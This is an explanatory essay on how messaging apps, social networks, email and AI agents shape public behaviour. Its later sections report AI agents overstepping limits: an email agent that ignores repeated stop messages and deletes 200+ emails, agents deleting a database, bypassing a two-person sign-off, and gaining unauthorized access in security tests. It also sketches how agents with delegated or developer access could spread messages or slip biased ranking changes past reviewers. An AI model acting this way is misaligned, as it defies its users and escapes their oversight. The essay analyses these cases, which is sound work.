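In mid-2018, WhatsApp users in India were forwarding false warnings about child kidnappers. In one attack that July, a crowd of more than 2,000 people in the southern state of Karnataka beat a 27-year-old software engineer to death after he and his friends offered chocolates to local children. AFP's *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings* (2018) reports that mobs had killed more than 20 people in two months after viral messages accused them of kidnapping or other crimes. One of the dead was an official whose job was to dispel such rumors. Poynter (2018) counts roughly a dozen deaths since May, almost the same period. The two outlets may have differed over which killings to attribute to rumors.

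Based on these reports, the messages very likely contributed to some of the killings. The reports can't show how many people would have died if the rumors had spread only by word of mouth. AFP notes that lynchings were not new in India, but that cheap smartphones let rumors reach remote areas faster than before.

*WhatsApp Has a New Plan for Fighting Its Lethal Fake News Problem* (Meyer, 2018) reports that WhatsApp itself had made mass forwarding easy only a few years earlier, when it started letting people forward a message to several groups at once. In July 2018, with the Indian government threatening legal action, the company began testing a forwarding limit of five chats for its 200 million Indian users and 20 chats elsewhere. It also removed a quick-forward button that appeared next to photos and videos in India, and it had just begun to label forwarded messages. The government wanted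 the company to trace provocative messages on official request as well, but WhatsApp refused to weaken its encryption.

When the five-chat limit went worldwide six months later, a spokesperson called five "a reasonable number to reach close friends while helping prevent abuse" (Owen, 2019). The company apparently didn't choose five by estimating how low the limit must be for rumors to die out. Pablo Ortellado, a Brazilian professor who had written about WhatsApp's role in his country's election, called for further restrictions, including smaller groups.

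### Did the limits work?

In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its limits, letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had passed through a chain of at least five people. Later that month the company reported that the number of these highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. It had credited its earlier limits with a 25% fall in all forwards.

The 70% figure probably overstates the drop in how often people saw these messages. Poynter reported in 2018 that some Brazilians were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages, which removed the forwarded label. Anyone who did this in 2020 would have lowered WhatsApp's count of highly forwarded messages without making the content rarer. But saving and resending a video takes more effort than forwarding it, so circulation very likely fell somewhat.

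There is little independent evidence on forwarding because outsiders can't observe encrypted private chats. The simulation by de Freitas Melo and colleagues is independent of the company, but it predates the one-chat limit. It also covers public groups rather than the family and neighborhood chats where many people presumably heard about kidnappers.

The company's figures measure forwarding, not violence, and no independent study seems to have established whether the limits saved lives. Comparing the number of killings before and after July 2018 would not isolate the limits' effect, because Indian authorities were also running awareness campaigns, sending out patrols and cutting off the internet in some areas, and a panic about kidnappers can fade by itself. WhatsApp could have tested the effect by introducing the limits in randomly chosen districts first. Leaving the other districts without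 them while people were dying would have been hard to justify, but even a delay of a few weeks would have provided a comparison.

### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Economists have tried harder to isolate a platform's effect on protest. In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary election set off protests in many cities. VK, a social network much like Facebook, was by far Russia's most popular, and activists created groups there for almost every city with a protest. But cities with many VK users might have protested more even without the network, for instance because they had more students.

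*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) therefore uses an accident of history that gave some cities more VK users than others. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and most of its first users were fellow students. They attracted friends and relatives back home, so VK got a head start in cities that happened to have sent many students to the university in Durov's years. The paper compares 625 cities by the number of students they sent in Durov's five-year cohort, holding constant the numbers they sent in the cohorts before and after. This instrumental-variable design uses only the part of VK's popularity that the student numbers predict.

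By one estimate, a 10% increase in a city's VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely on the first weekend after the election and increased the number of protesters by 19%. In a check on this result, VK's popularity in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before VK existed.

The main objection comes from a mistake the researchers later found in their own data. *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reports that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates, so their distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg were wrong too. The original analysis held these distances constant. With the correct distances, the student numbers hardly predicted VK use. The F-statistic, a measure of the instrument's strength that researchers usually want above 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. With an instrument this weak, the design can't distinguish a large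 effect from none.

Enikolopov and colleagues consider this a technical problem. The two corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated, and the original result returns if the analysis includes only one. They prefer to use driving distances instead of straight-line distances. The F-statistic then rises to 14, and a 10% increase in users raises the probability of a protest by about 4 percentage points, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 11. The effect on the number of protesters is even less certain, ranging from about 1% to more than 50%.

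The study's tables give some reason for doubt. The effects of the two straight-line distances are both estimated precisely, which would be unlikely if the distances were too similar to separate. VK was more popular in cities that were closer to Saint Petersburg than their distance from Moscow would suggest. Perhaps these cities had stronger ties to Saint Petersburg, which led more of their residents to study there and more to use VK. The size of the effect is also unclear. Relating VK use directly to protest, without the student numbers but with the same background factors held constant, gives about half a point for 10% more users, an eighth of the preferred estimate.

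The evidence suggests that VK helped by making protests easier to organize, rather than by persuading people to oppose the government. Enikolopov and colleagues found that VK increased votes for the government, and that posts on the network were not hostile to it on average. But VK made it easier for people who were already angry to find out when and where to meet, and to see that others were going. Its effect on protests was larger in big cities, where organizing is harder. Among large cities, the effect was smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud widely on both. VK had no visible effect on protests until a large enough share of a city's population used it. Their later summary, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), cautions that the protests took the government by surprise, and that a prepared government could censor plans to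 meet.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Germany took in around a million refugees in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. They measured hostility online by counting the posts each week that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. They estimated each town's exposure by looking up where almost 40,000 users of that page lived. In weeks with more posts, attacks rose more in towns with more of these users.

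That pattern might only reflect where people with far-right views live. Müller and Schwarz therefore studied eight large Facebook outages and hundreds of local internet failures that lasted at least a day, because these cut people off from Facebook without changing their views. During both kinds of outage, the link between AfD posts and local attacks disappeared.

The best-known estimate, which the New York Times reported in 2018, is that anti-refugee attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. That figure comes from an earlier draft, and Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* points out that the researchers had already lowered it to 35%. The researchers also told the Times that the effect drove about a tenth of all anti-refugee violence.

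Techdirt criticizes how the study measures Facebook use. Facebook had not released the necessary data, so besides the AfD page, the researchers counted local users of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. This makes some sense, since Nutella's fans come from every region and class, and the result was similar. In the same article, Dean Eckles, a statistician at MIT, makes a more serious criticism. He notes that the 2018 draft tested the robustness of the basic correlation but not of the results from outages.

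The causal claim depends on those outages, and the local ones provide very little data. The summary statistics in the 2019 version imply that only about 310 of 495,726 combinations of town and week had a local internet outage. At the average rate of attacks, we would expect about two attacks in total across those 310, and there would be none about one time in eight by chance alone. The Facebook outages are more informative because they affected the whole country, where about 30 attacks occurred in a typical week. But these outages fell in only about nine weeks, which may have been unusual in other ways. Facebook outages also tend to last hours, so it would be surprising if one prevented a week's worth of Facebook-related attacks.

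The same two researchers found a similar pattern in the United States, where anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in places with more Twitter users during Donald Trump's political rise. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis and confirmed that one standard deviation more Twitter use goes with 32% more hate crimes. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the design isolates Twitter's effect.

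Germany also tried to reduce hateful posts directly, with a law that required large platforms to remove them within 24 hours. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) associates the law with a 4% fall in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees.

### Twitter and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of thousands of technology start-ups. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise money. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the following morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank that day.

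Unlike the rumors in India, a rumor about a bank can give people a reason to act even if they don't believe it. If other customers are about to withdraw, the last in line may not get all their money back. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so its customers had a lot to lose by waiting. Tweets could therefore cause withdrawals just by showing that other customers were worried.

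*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter made the crisis worse. The researchers compared many US banks by how much people had tweeted about each one before the run. Banks with more of these earlier tweets lost more of their stock-market value in March, even after the researchers accounted for losses on bonds and the share of uninsured deposits. The link was stronger at banks that were already vulnerable on those two measures. During the run, heavy tweeting about a bank predicted hourly falls in its share price, and negative tweets from people in the start-up community had a particularly strong effect.

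The main objection is that the banks people tweeted about were not chosen at random. If a bank's customers use Twitter heavily, they probably also know one another, follow financial news and can move money from their phones, so they might have left just as quickly without Twitter. Founders and investors were also warning one another by phone, email and private chat, which public tweets don't capture. The hour-by-hour results are more convincing about timing, but bad news can cause both the tweets and the selling. These results also concern share prices, which reflect investors' expectations as well as depositors' actions.

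So Twitter probably sped up the run, but the study doesn't show whether the bank would have survived without the tweets. The bank's losses were real, and a slower run might only have given regulators a few more days to find a buyer.

### Spreading a fear and choosing an outcome

In all these cases, people already feared or wanted something before the messages reached them. Russian voters were angry about a stolen election, and the bank's customers had good reason to worry about their money. People in India really were afraid of losing a child, though the kidnappers were imaginary. Müller and Schwarz do not claim that social media causes attacks on refugees "out of thin air", and they assume that the hatred has many other sources. The platforms seem to have made the response faster or larger.

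Nobody at these companies chose the result, either, and the evidence from Russia shows how hard it would have been to choose one. If the estimates are right, more VK users meant more protests against the government and also more votes for it, so someone who promoted VK to achieve one would have got the other as well.

This makes the cases a poor guide to what someone could achieve on purpose. Someone who plants a rumor controls the wording and the first recipients, but not how many readers pass it on. If each forwarder leads to an average of 0.8 new ones, each planted copy produces only five forwarders in total, counting the first, so a big effect requires planting many copies. If the average is above one, the rumor can spread without further help, but its author can't control where it stops or whom it hurts. Whoever started the kidnapping rumors could not have known that a man in Karnataka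 would offer chocolates to children. That lack of control matters less to someone who wants disorder and doesn't care who gets hurt.

The operator of a messaging app can raise or lower the average spread of all rumors at once, without writing any of them. WhatsApp set limits to slow messages down, and it could just as easily remove those limits. Based on the company's own figure, undoing the 2020 change would more than triple the number of highly forwarded messages if users went back to their old habits.

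## What influence comes with control of email?

The influence depends on which part of email someone controls. Anyone with a list of addresses can write to a million people, though most will ignore the message. An email provider can hide or deliver the mail that other people write to its users. Someone with access to one person's mailbox reaches only that person, but can impersonate them almost everywhere online.

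### Official letters about flu shots

Some of the best evidence on how sending messages influences people comes from Denmark, where people aged 15 and over automatically get official mail through a government system called Digital Post. The system notifies them of each new letter by ordinary email and text message. In three large trials, researchers used it to send flu vaccination letters to randomly chosen people, then checked national health records to see who got the shot. *Electronic nudges to increase influenza vaccination uptake in Denmark* (Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the first trial, NUDGE-FLU. The same team reported the other two in *Electronic nudges for sustained influenza vaccination uptake in older adults* (2024) and *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Patients With Chronic Diseases* (2024).

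| Trial | Participants | Vaccinated, no trial letter | Vaccinated, trial letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE-FLU, 2022–23 | 964,870 people aged 65 and over | 80.12% | 81.00% (best of nine letters) | 0.89 points |
| NUDGE-FLU-2, 2023–24 | 881,373 people aged 65 and over | 76.02% | 76.32% (all six letters) | 0.31 points |
| NUDGE-FLU-CHRONIC, 2023–24 | 299,881 people aged 18 to 64 with a chronic disease | 27.9% | 39.6% (all six letters) | 11.7 points |

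Among older people, the letters did very little. Only two of the nine letters in the first trial clearly raised vaccination, one that described possible benefits for the heart and a standard letter that was sent twice. The best of nine results is probably partly luck, and the effect was smaller the next winter, when none of the six letters had a significant effect by itself.

The effect on younger people with chronic diseases was more than ten times as large. About 213,000 of them got a letter, so the trial led to roughly 25,000 extra vaccinations. In *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*, Lassen, Johansen and colleagues (2024) point out that the Danish Health Authority already sends everyone over 65 a letter about the vaccine, but doesn't send one to younger people. Many of the younger participants may not have known they could get the shot for free. The letter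 told them this, gave them a booking link and carried the name of a doctor at a regional university hospital.

Sanofi, which makes flu vaccines, funded the first trial, but the results come from national records, so the funding is unlikely to have affected them much. It is less clear that the extra vaccinations improved anyone's health. Among participants with diabetes, 0.7% went to the hospital with flu or pneumonia, whether or not they had received a letter. Such cases are so rare at that age that the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

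### Emailed appeals to vote

Emails asking people to vote have mostly failed to raise turnout. *Does Email Boost Turnout?* (Nickerson, 2008) reports 13 field experiments on 232,716 people that found no effect on registration or turnout. The nonprofit Vote.org later emailed polling-place information and reminders to half of a group of 510,079 voters, and turnout did not rise, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Why Texting Beats Email for GOTV*.

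Email seems to work better when it makes a task easier. In 2010, Bennion and Nickerson (2021) ran an experiment with more than 130,000 unregistered students at 25 colleges. An email with a link to a downloadable form raised registration by 0.6 percentage points but had no effect on turnout. An email with a link to an online registration site raised registration by 1.2 points.

An email's influence also depends on who sends it. For *Emails from Official Sources Can Increase Turnout*, Malhotra, Michelson and Valenzuela (2012) worked with the registrar, the elected official who runs local elections, in San Mateo County, California. In three rounds of experiments, unsolicited emails from the registrar raised turnout by a small but statistically significant amount. Identical messages from a fictional voter group had no measurable effect.

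Since the wording was the same, the difference must come from the sender. People may have been more likely to open an official's email or to trust it. Spam filters may also have treated the two senders differently. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also compared a real official with a group nobody had heard of, so a well-known organization might have done better. The Danish trials don't help here because every letter came through the same official system.

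An email from a stranger can backfire. For *Email mobilization*, Rivera, Hughes and Gell-Redman used Florida's public voter roll, which includes some voters' email addresses, to send a reminder to vote the day before the 2016 presidential election. The email came from the university address of a political scientist on the team. Among 328,181 people who had not voted early in person, turnout was 0.53 percentage points lower for those assigned to get the email (range about 0.2 to 0.9). The drop was 2.2 points among Black voters and about one point among Latino voters, with no clear change among white voters.

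The team estimates that the reminder may have kept about 1,400 people from voting. Around 700 people replied, many in anxious language, so the researchers suspect that the email caused stress. But they could not tell who had opened it, and their design can't show why turnout fell.

In October 2020, voters in Florida and several other states got emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and threatened Democrats with violence unless they voted for Donald Trump. US officials publicly blamed Iran within days, and in 2021 federal prosecutors charged two Iranian men. According to the indictment, the conspirators had obtained data on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website and sent the threats to tens of thousands of people.

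No one seems to have measured how the threats affected turnout. National turnout that year was the highest in more than a century, but some recipients may still have stayed home. If the threats had the same effect as the Florida reminder, 50,000 of them would have reduced the number of votes by about 265. The true effect could be larger, because a threat is more frightening than a reminder. The threats could also have made some people more determined to vote. Investigators with a list of the recipients could compare their voting records with those of similar people who got no email, but that would miss any effect on the many people who only heard about the threats in the news.

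### Spam filters and campaign mail

All these senders depended on email providers to deliver their messages, and people rarely open their spam folders.

Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled campaign mail around the 2020 US election. They created 102 email accounts and signed them up for mail from 236 presidential, Senate and House candidates. Between July and November the accounts received 318,108 messages.

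In the 66 accounts where the researchers left the mail untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. The other two services, Outlook and Yahoo, sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's spam rate was 95.8% for Democrats and 75.4% for Republicans, and Yahoo's was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats.

The gap might arise because the two parties write different kinds of email. To check, Iqbal and colleagues compared messages that were similar in length, number of links and other features, and separately compared messages on similar topics. The gap in Gmail was still above 40 points. But they could match only on features they could see, which didn't include how often other users had reported each sender as spam. Those reports could explain much of the gap. The researchers accept that the filters may have learned from them,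 and say they have no reason to believe the companies created the differences deliberately.

The researchers used the remaining 36 accounts to test whether users could retrain the filters. Reading every message made almost no difference, but moving messages between folders had a large effect in Gmail after five rounds.

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam | Gap |
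|---|---|---|---|
| Left the mail untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 points |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 points |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 points |

A Gmail user who wanted Republican mail could therefore get nearly all of it by moving it out of the spam folder a few times. In Outlook, doing the same lowered the spam rate by only 5 points for Democratic mail and 8.3 points for Republican mail. Each of these tests used only four accounts per service, though the filters had treated the untouched accounts very consistently.

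The accounts were all new, and few real voters sign up for mail from more than 200 candidates, so we can't infer from the 67.6% figure how much Republican mail ordinary Gmail users missed. The audit also didn't measure whether filtering reduced any candidate's votes or donations.

### The dispute over Gmail

The Republican National Committee (RNC) used the audit as evidence against Google. Fortune (2022) reported that Google replied that it does not filter by political affiliation and that its filters "reflect users' actions". The RNC also complained to the Federal Election Commission that the filtering was an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint because Google had credibly shown that it ran the filter for commercial reasons, according to TechYes' *Judge dismisses republican national committee gmail spam case*.

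In October 2022 the RNC sued Google, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. A district judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The appeals judges wrote that the RNC had provided "little certainty about the extent of any economic harm". They ruled only that the RNC's allegations didn't amount to a valid claim under the laws it had cited, and did not decide whether the filter was biased. Goldman (2026), a law professor, says in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that the evidence of partisan bias has never been credible and that the researchers who did the audit criticized the RNC's reading of it.

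Political pressure on Google continued anyway. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). His letter relied mainly on press reports. But experts who track spam said in Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) that filters blocked more mail from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, than from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, because WinRed's methods were more like a spammer's.

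Since September 8, 2026, Google has let verified political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if their spam rate stays below 0.3%, according to Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political*.

*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports on a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods in 2025 when WinRed emails were going to spam. First-time donations fell by 83% among Outlook users from February to April, and by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo from late June to mid-September. Ellis and Powell estimate that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million.

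The first period is more convincing because the problem affected only Outlook. If donations from Gmail and Yahoo users held up in the same months, a lull in political news can't explain the fall. The dollar figure is harder to believe because it works out to about $820 per missing donation, a lot for a first online gift. It may include money the researchers expected the same people to give later. Some of these people probably donated through a website or a text message instead. The study estimates only donations, and the effect on votes hasn't been measured.

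The second period ended when Google stopped using a popular blacklist that was wrongly flagging the emails. Someone who controlled such a list could influence what several providers deliver without access to any of their systems.

### The keys to one mailbox

Most websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent to their email address. Anyone who can read a person's email can therefore often take over their shopping, social media and work accounts. A second check, such as a physical security key, can prevent this, but many accounts don't have one, and some services send the code for this check by email too.

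Whoever controls a mailbox can also write in its owner's name, so the influence it gives depends mostly on who the owner is. Most people's accounts would reach a few hundred contacts. But a false message from the real account of San Mateo's registrar would carry the authority that the fictional voter group lacked.

Some people now give AI agents this kind of access on purpose. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main Gmail inbox to OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

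Yue repeatedly messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent preparing to trash all emails older than February 15 except those on a list to keep. Yue had to run to the computer and shut the agent down.

Yue thinks the size of the inbox caused the failure. An AI model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task exceeds that limit, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait was apparently lost when this happened. She had beforehand deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but told another user that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

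This explanation comes from Yue, but it fits what happened. Her rule existed only as text the agent could lose, but its permission to delete mail remained. If the agent had been able to read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents and lists this one as a failed attempt to regain control. Yue had time to reach her computer, but in another case in the paper, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so a user can often undo a mass deletion. But the user usually can't recall an email that an agent has sent to someone outside the company.

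## What would each level of access let an AI agent do?

Yue's agent had access to one mailbox. An agent could also have much less than that, such as a new social media account with no followers, or much more, such as write access to the live system that serves every user. Most of this range falls into five levels: ordinary accounts, delegated access to many users' accounts, advertiser or developer access, employee credentials, and production access, which includes control of a ranking model. (Delegated access is permission that a user gives an agent to act through that user's own account.)

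### Ordinary accounts

An agent with ordinary accounts can post, reply, like other people's posts and send messages. Its posts reach its followers and anyone else the feed ranking shows them to. Platforms check new accounts and remove many fake ones, so running thousands of accounts takes effort. An AI agent can do more with these accounts than a person could, because it can talk to many people at once and AI models have become very persuasive in conversation.

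*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the setups tested, people ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. The estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points.

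A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies that the message had an effect of about 7 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it information about the participant added less than half a point. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

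An agent could do this with a small, freely available model. The effect of one such model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating one version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Safeguards on the leading companies' models therefore can't prevent all such persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer models with people in 18,978 text conversations. The AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Of these debaters, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI, but the AI still beat them.

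| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI slowed to human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. It seems to win more through the amount it writes than through any special skill with arguments.

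The AI also changed what people did. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. But four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An agent trying to influence an election would have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them.

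All these participants had signed up for a paid study. On a real platform, most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss policy for nine minutes. Suppose an agent's accounts reach 150,000 people and 1% of them agree to talk. If the views of those 1,500 people shift by an average of 9.4 points, the average shift across all 150,000 is only 0.09 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is.

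Many accounts working together might be able to do more. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents coordinate toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, can work across platforms and need little human oversight. One of the main risks the paper describes is that a swarm could create the appearance of agreement. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand accounts that look independent could make a fringe view seem common. This might influence even readers who would find no single post convincing.

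The main documented case suggests that such accounts have little effect on the public as a whole. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a covert operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues respond that AI removes limits on cost and speed that held back operations run by people. A single operator could control thousands of AI personas that post and test new messages around the clock. That would produce far more content, but it isn't clear that the Russian operation failed for lack of content. If most posts reach the same 1% of users, writing ten times as many mainly gives those users more to read. The personas would also have to win followers in communities that such accounts don't normally reach. Schroeder and colleagues think AI agents could do this by studying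 who follows whom and imitating each group's language. They call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize", and nobody seems to have measured how such personas affect real voters.

Harassment requires much less reach. A thousand accounts each sending ten messages a day will hardly change a national debate, but the same 10,000 daily messages sent to one journalist or election official could drive that person out of public life. Platforms look for accounts that behave alike, and these are harder to detect when each one writes differently. Real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts, so a platform that reacts too quickly will silence some of them.

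### Delegated access to many users' accounts

An agent with delegated access can write to people in the name of someone they know. In the persuasion experiments, the AI and the participants were strangers, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. The agent's reach depends on how many users connect their accounts and how many contacts each has.

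An agent acting for 100,000 people could send a reminder to vote to ten close friends of each, reaching a million people if no two users share a friend. In Facebook's experiments, each close friend who got the election message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points in 2010 and by 0.10 points in 2012. At those rates, the reminders would produce about 1,000 to 2,200 extra votes. The number could be higher, because a personal message is more direct than whatever influence passed between Facebook friends. It could be much lower if the messages didn't sound like the people who supposedly wrote them.

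Friends can also ask the user about a strange message, and once one user discovers what the agent is doing, others may disconnect the agent too. This makes a long secret campaign harder to run through real people's accounts than through fake ones. A single burst of messages would be easier, since the agent could send them all before anyone had time to complain.

The permissions users grant are the main limit on what an agent can do. An agent that can only read mail or write drafts can't send anything by itself. But users don't always know what they have allowed. In some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, users couldn't tell what an agent could see or do on their behalf.

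The deletion of Yue's emails is an example of what can go wrong in one account. There seems to be no documented case of one agent causing similar damage in thousands of accounts at once, but everyone who uses an agent is exposed to its faults. A bad update from the company that makes it could cause the same problem for all of them in one day.

Agents could also cause crowding without any faulty update or hostile intent. If thousands of people ask the same agent for the quietest time to visit a clinic, it may give all of them the same answer. Navigation apps have already caused this problem by sending many drivers down the same shortcut.

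### Advertiser or developer access

Advertisers can pay to reach people who don't follow them. According to Adobe's *The biggest updates in social media* (2025), X offered users 225,000 to 543,000 impressions (single showings of a post) for $1,000. If that price held for a much larger order, 100 million impressions would cost about $184,000 to $444,000. That could mean 10 million people each seeing the post ten times.

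An advertiser controls the wording of an ad and has some control over who sees it, but the platform decides whether to run it. Ads also cost money, and the payment method makes an agent easier to trace than if it used only free accounts. Paid reach doesn't guarantee influence, since neither of the two 2020 experiments on political ads found an effect on turnout. An agent could test more versions of an ad than a human campaign could, but it would be trying to improve on an average effect close to zero.

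Developers can also get delegated access on many platforms, which let outside apps read data or post for users who connect them. On X, outsiders can submit changes to the ranking software. After X published more of its code in August 2026, its head of product told TechCrunch that the company's engineers would consider these submissions, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

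AI agents write code well, so one could easily submit a change. It would affect users only if an X engineer accepted it. A reviewer would probably notice a rule that promoted one candidate, but might miss a change that looked like a technical improvement but favored certain posts. So far, no submitted change is known to have altered what X's users believe or do.

Published code also helps people who only have ordinary accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that people could use the information in Twitter's 2023 release to game the ranking.

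### Employee credentials

The changes an agent could make with employee credentials depend on the employee's role. A support worker may be able to lock individual accounts, while some engineers can change settings for all users. Companies usually limit each employee to certain systems, log what they do and have colleagues review important changes.

In March 2026 an AI agent contributed to a data exposure inside Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used one of the company's agents to analyze it. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that Meta confirmed the agent gave faulty guidance, and that an engineer who acted on it made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who should not have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours.

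A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026), which leaves open whether any employee looked at the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* adds that the agent reportedly posted its advice on the forum without approval.

Although some headlines called the agent "rogue", such as Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the agent only gave bad advice in the account that Meta confirmed, and a person with the necessary permissions carried it out. Denying the agent write access to the data systems would not have prevented this. The incident had no known effect on the public's behavior, since it changed who could see certain data and left users' feeds unchanged.

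Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. It took a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

Breaking a service is much easier than steering its users, because a single mistake can cause an outage, while moving people toward a chosen outcome requires knowing how they will respond. The two incidents are therefore better evidence that agents with insider access can cause disruption than that they could influence opinion.

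An agent may also move beyond the level of access it started with. Anthropic (2026) has confirmed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case of unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

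### Production access and X's ranking model

An agent with production access could change route weights, notifications, spam filters or feed rankings for every user of a service. Automated checks might not stop a change that left the servers healthy, but employees might notice something odd, and users might complain or leave.

The best evidence of what such changes can do comes from companies' own experiments, such as Facebook's voting message and Google's rerouting. Neither company was trying to have the largest possible effect, so an agent with that goal could achieve more.

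X's feed-ranking system is unusually open to inspection. The company released the code for a new version in January 2026 and added to it in May and August. In the documentation for the May release, X (2026) explains how the For You feed chooses posts.

One component, Thunder, collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts by other accounts. It represents the user's past activity as a list of numbers and each post as another list, then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, for a user at (3, 1), a post at (2, 0) would score 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and a post at (0, 4) would score 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, so Phoenix would rank the first post higher.

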